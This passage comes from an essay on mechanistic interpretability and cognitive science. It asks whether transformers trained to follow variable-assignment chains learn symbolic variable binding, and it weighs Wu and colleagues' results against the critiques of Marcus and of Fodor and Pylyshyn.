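The size of the 12-layer model's token vectors suggests why. Each token starts as a vector with 512 entries, but the letters and digits together span at most 36 dimensions. A new symbol with a random vector would have, on average, only about 7% of its squared length in those dimensions. Training can teach the heads to match and copy vectors within those dimensions while doing little to determine what happens in other directions.

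Boix-Adserà and colleagues propose adding two trainable parameters to each attention head, which can reduce the amount of data needed. Two could be enough if one scaled a direct comparison of the vectors at two positions and the other scaled a direct copy. Both operations work for any vector, including one the model has never seen. Such a change would give the architecture something close to the copy instruction that Marcus said networks lack.

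New names and new numbers would also test different abilities in an assignment program. The model has to match a new name to the same name on another line, but the answer is still a familiar digit. If the number is new, the model has to produce it as the answer. Wu and colleagues' model uses separate weights to read tokens and to produce them, so it has to learn each digit's output separately, for example that the input 7 corresponds to the output 7. Marcus found the same limitation in his output units. Even if the attention heads copied an unseen digit perfectly, the model would have no reliable way to answer with it.

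A fair experiment would therefore start by testing variable names the model hasn't been trained on. Researchers could train the model on 20 letters, give the other six random vectors, and test whether it can follow chains through them. Success would be strong evidence of a general matching operation, while failure would show that the model had learned to match particular letters, even though it combines them freely with digits.

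### How much the architecture supplies

Wu and colleagues conclude that transformers can learn systematic variable binding "without explicit architectural support". The model has no slots labelled as variables and no assignment instruction, so in a narrow sense this is correct. But the paper's own introduction describes the residual stream as a kind of read/write memory that attention heads can address. Dividing up the work of a lookup shows how much is in place before training starts:

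| Part of the lookup | What the architecture provides | What training adds |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | A separate vector for every token | Different directions for names and numbers |
| Binding | Heads that can move information between tokens | Heads that attach a name to the value beside it |
| Retrieval | Comparison of vectors, and copying from the best match | Comparison by name, and copying of the number |
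| Repetition | The same weights at every position, and several layers | Lookups in successive layers that fit together |

Attention is also close to Smolensky's method. Without the softmax, a head with the query vector $q$ outputs

$$\sum_j (q\cdot k_j)\,v_j=\Big(\sum_j v_j k_j^{\top}\Big)q,$$

where $k_j$ and $v_j$ are the vectors it compares and copies at position $j$. The matrix in brackets is a sum of tensor products, and multiplying it by $q$ is the unbinding step. Every attention head can therefore bind and unbind from the start. The softmax makes the selection sharper, so the names don't need to be exactly at right angles.

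Marcus listed ways to build binding into a network, such as attaching a shared identification code to a variable and its value, or giving each variable its own bank of units. A transformer that follows assignment chains uses something like both. The name it attaches to a value serves as the code, and each token position has its own vector. The main difference is that the transformer learns the codes during training instead of having a designer choose them.

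The comparison with computer memory is limited because assignment chains set each variable only once, so a model can succeed on them without replacing a value. A computer can write a new value over an old one, which is part of what Gallistel and King mean by read/write memory. Open pretrained models performed noticeably worse on programs that reset variables.

Wu and colleagues trained only transformers, so their experiment can't show how much of the result depends on attention. It would help to train other networks on the same programs, such as a recurrent network, which has to carry all the assignments forward in one state, or a transformer whose heads attend only by distance and so can't match names. If either learned to follow chains as well as an ordinary transformer, built-in matching would not be essential. If both failed despite having enough capacity and data, the critics could fairly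 say that the architecture supplied the crucial operation.

### Refutation or implementation

On one reading, the trained models refute the critique. They start with random weights and, from examples alone, learn separate representations of names and numbers, a lookup that works for new pairs, and a way to chain lookups. Any claim that networks cannot learn these features from data would be wrong, at least for networks with attention.

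The critics' actual claims were narrower. Marcus's argument covers feedforward and simple recurrent networks, and he expected that an architecture with suitable built-in machinery could succeed. Fodor and Pylyshyn had already accepted that a network could implement a classical system. They required the symbols such a system operates on to be explicit, but allowed its rules to be part of the wiring. In the 12-layer model, the names and numbers are in identifiable parts of the residual stream, and the lookup procedure is in the weights. On this reading, the model has learned to implement a classical memory.

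The two readings are partly compatible, because one is about how a network acquires variable binding and the other is about what it has acquired. They conflict over whether the trained model is an alternative to a symbolic system. Marcus's standard, that two systems are equivalent if their predictions and internal states correspond, can be applied here. The longer route in the 12-layer model meets it fairly well, since the root value moves from line to line much as it does in an eager interpreter. The direct route from line 1 doesn't meet it, because it has no variable lookup step and gives wrong answers that an interpreter never would. The model as a whole is therefore neither a clean implementation of a symbolic system nor an alternative that does without variables.

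More complete interventions could make this judgement firmer. Researchers would first have to specify the classical algorithm, including which name and value each line should hold after each layer, and then swap references as well as root values. A good match across all kinds of programs would be evidence that the model implements the classical algorithm. If the model remained accurate but its internal states matched no reasonable symbolic algorithm, it would be the kind of alternative that connectionists were looking for.

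A model's errors could also help show whether it handles variables symbolically. Fodor and Pylyshyn describe learning in connectionist networks as sensitive to frequency, because connections reflect how often things occur together. A copy instruction, by contrast, works equally well on common and rare values. Researchers could make some letters rare in training, or pair a letter with only a few of the digits, and then test all combinations equally often. If errors depended mainly on chain depth and the number of layers, the model would resemble a symbolic system with limited resources. If they followed the training frequencies, its variables would still depend on the particular values it had learned to associate with them.
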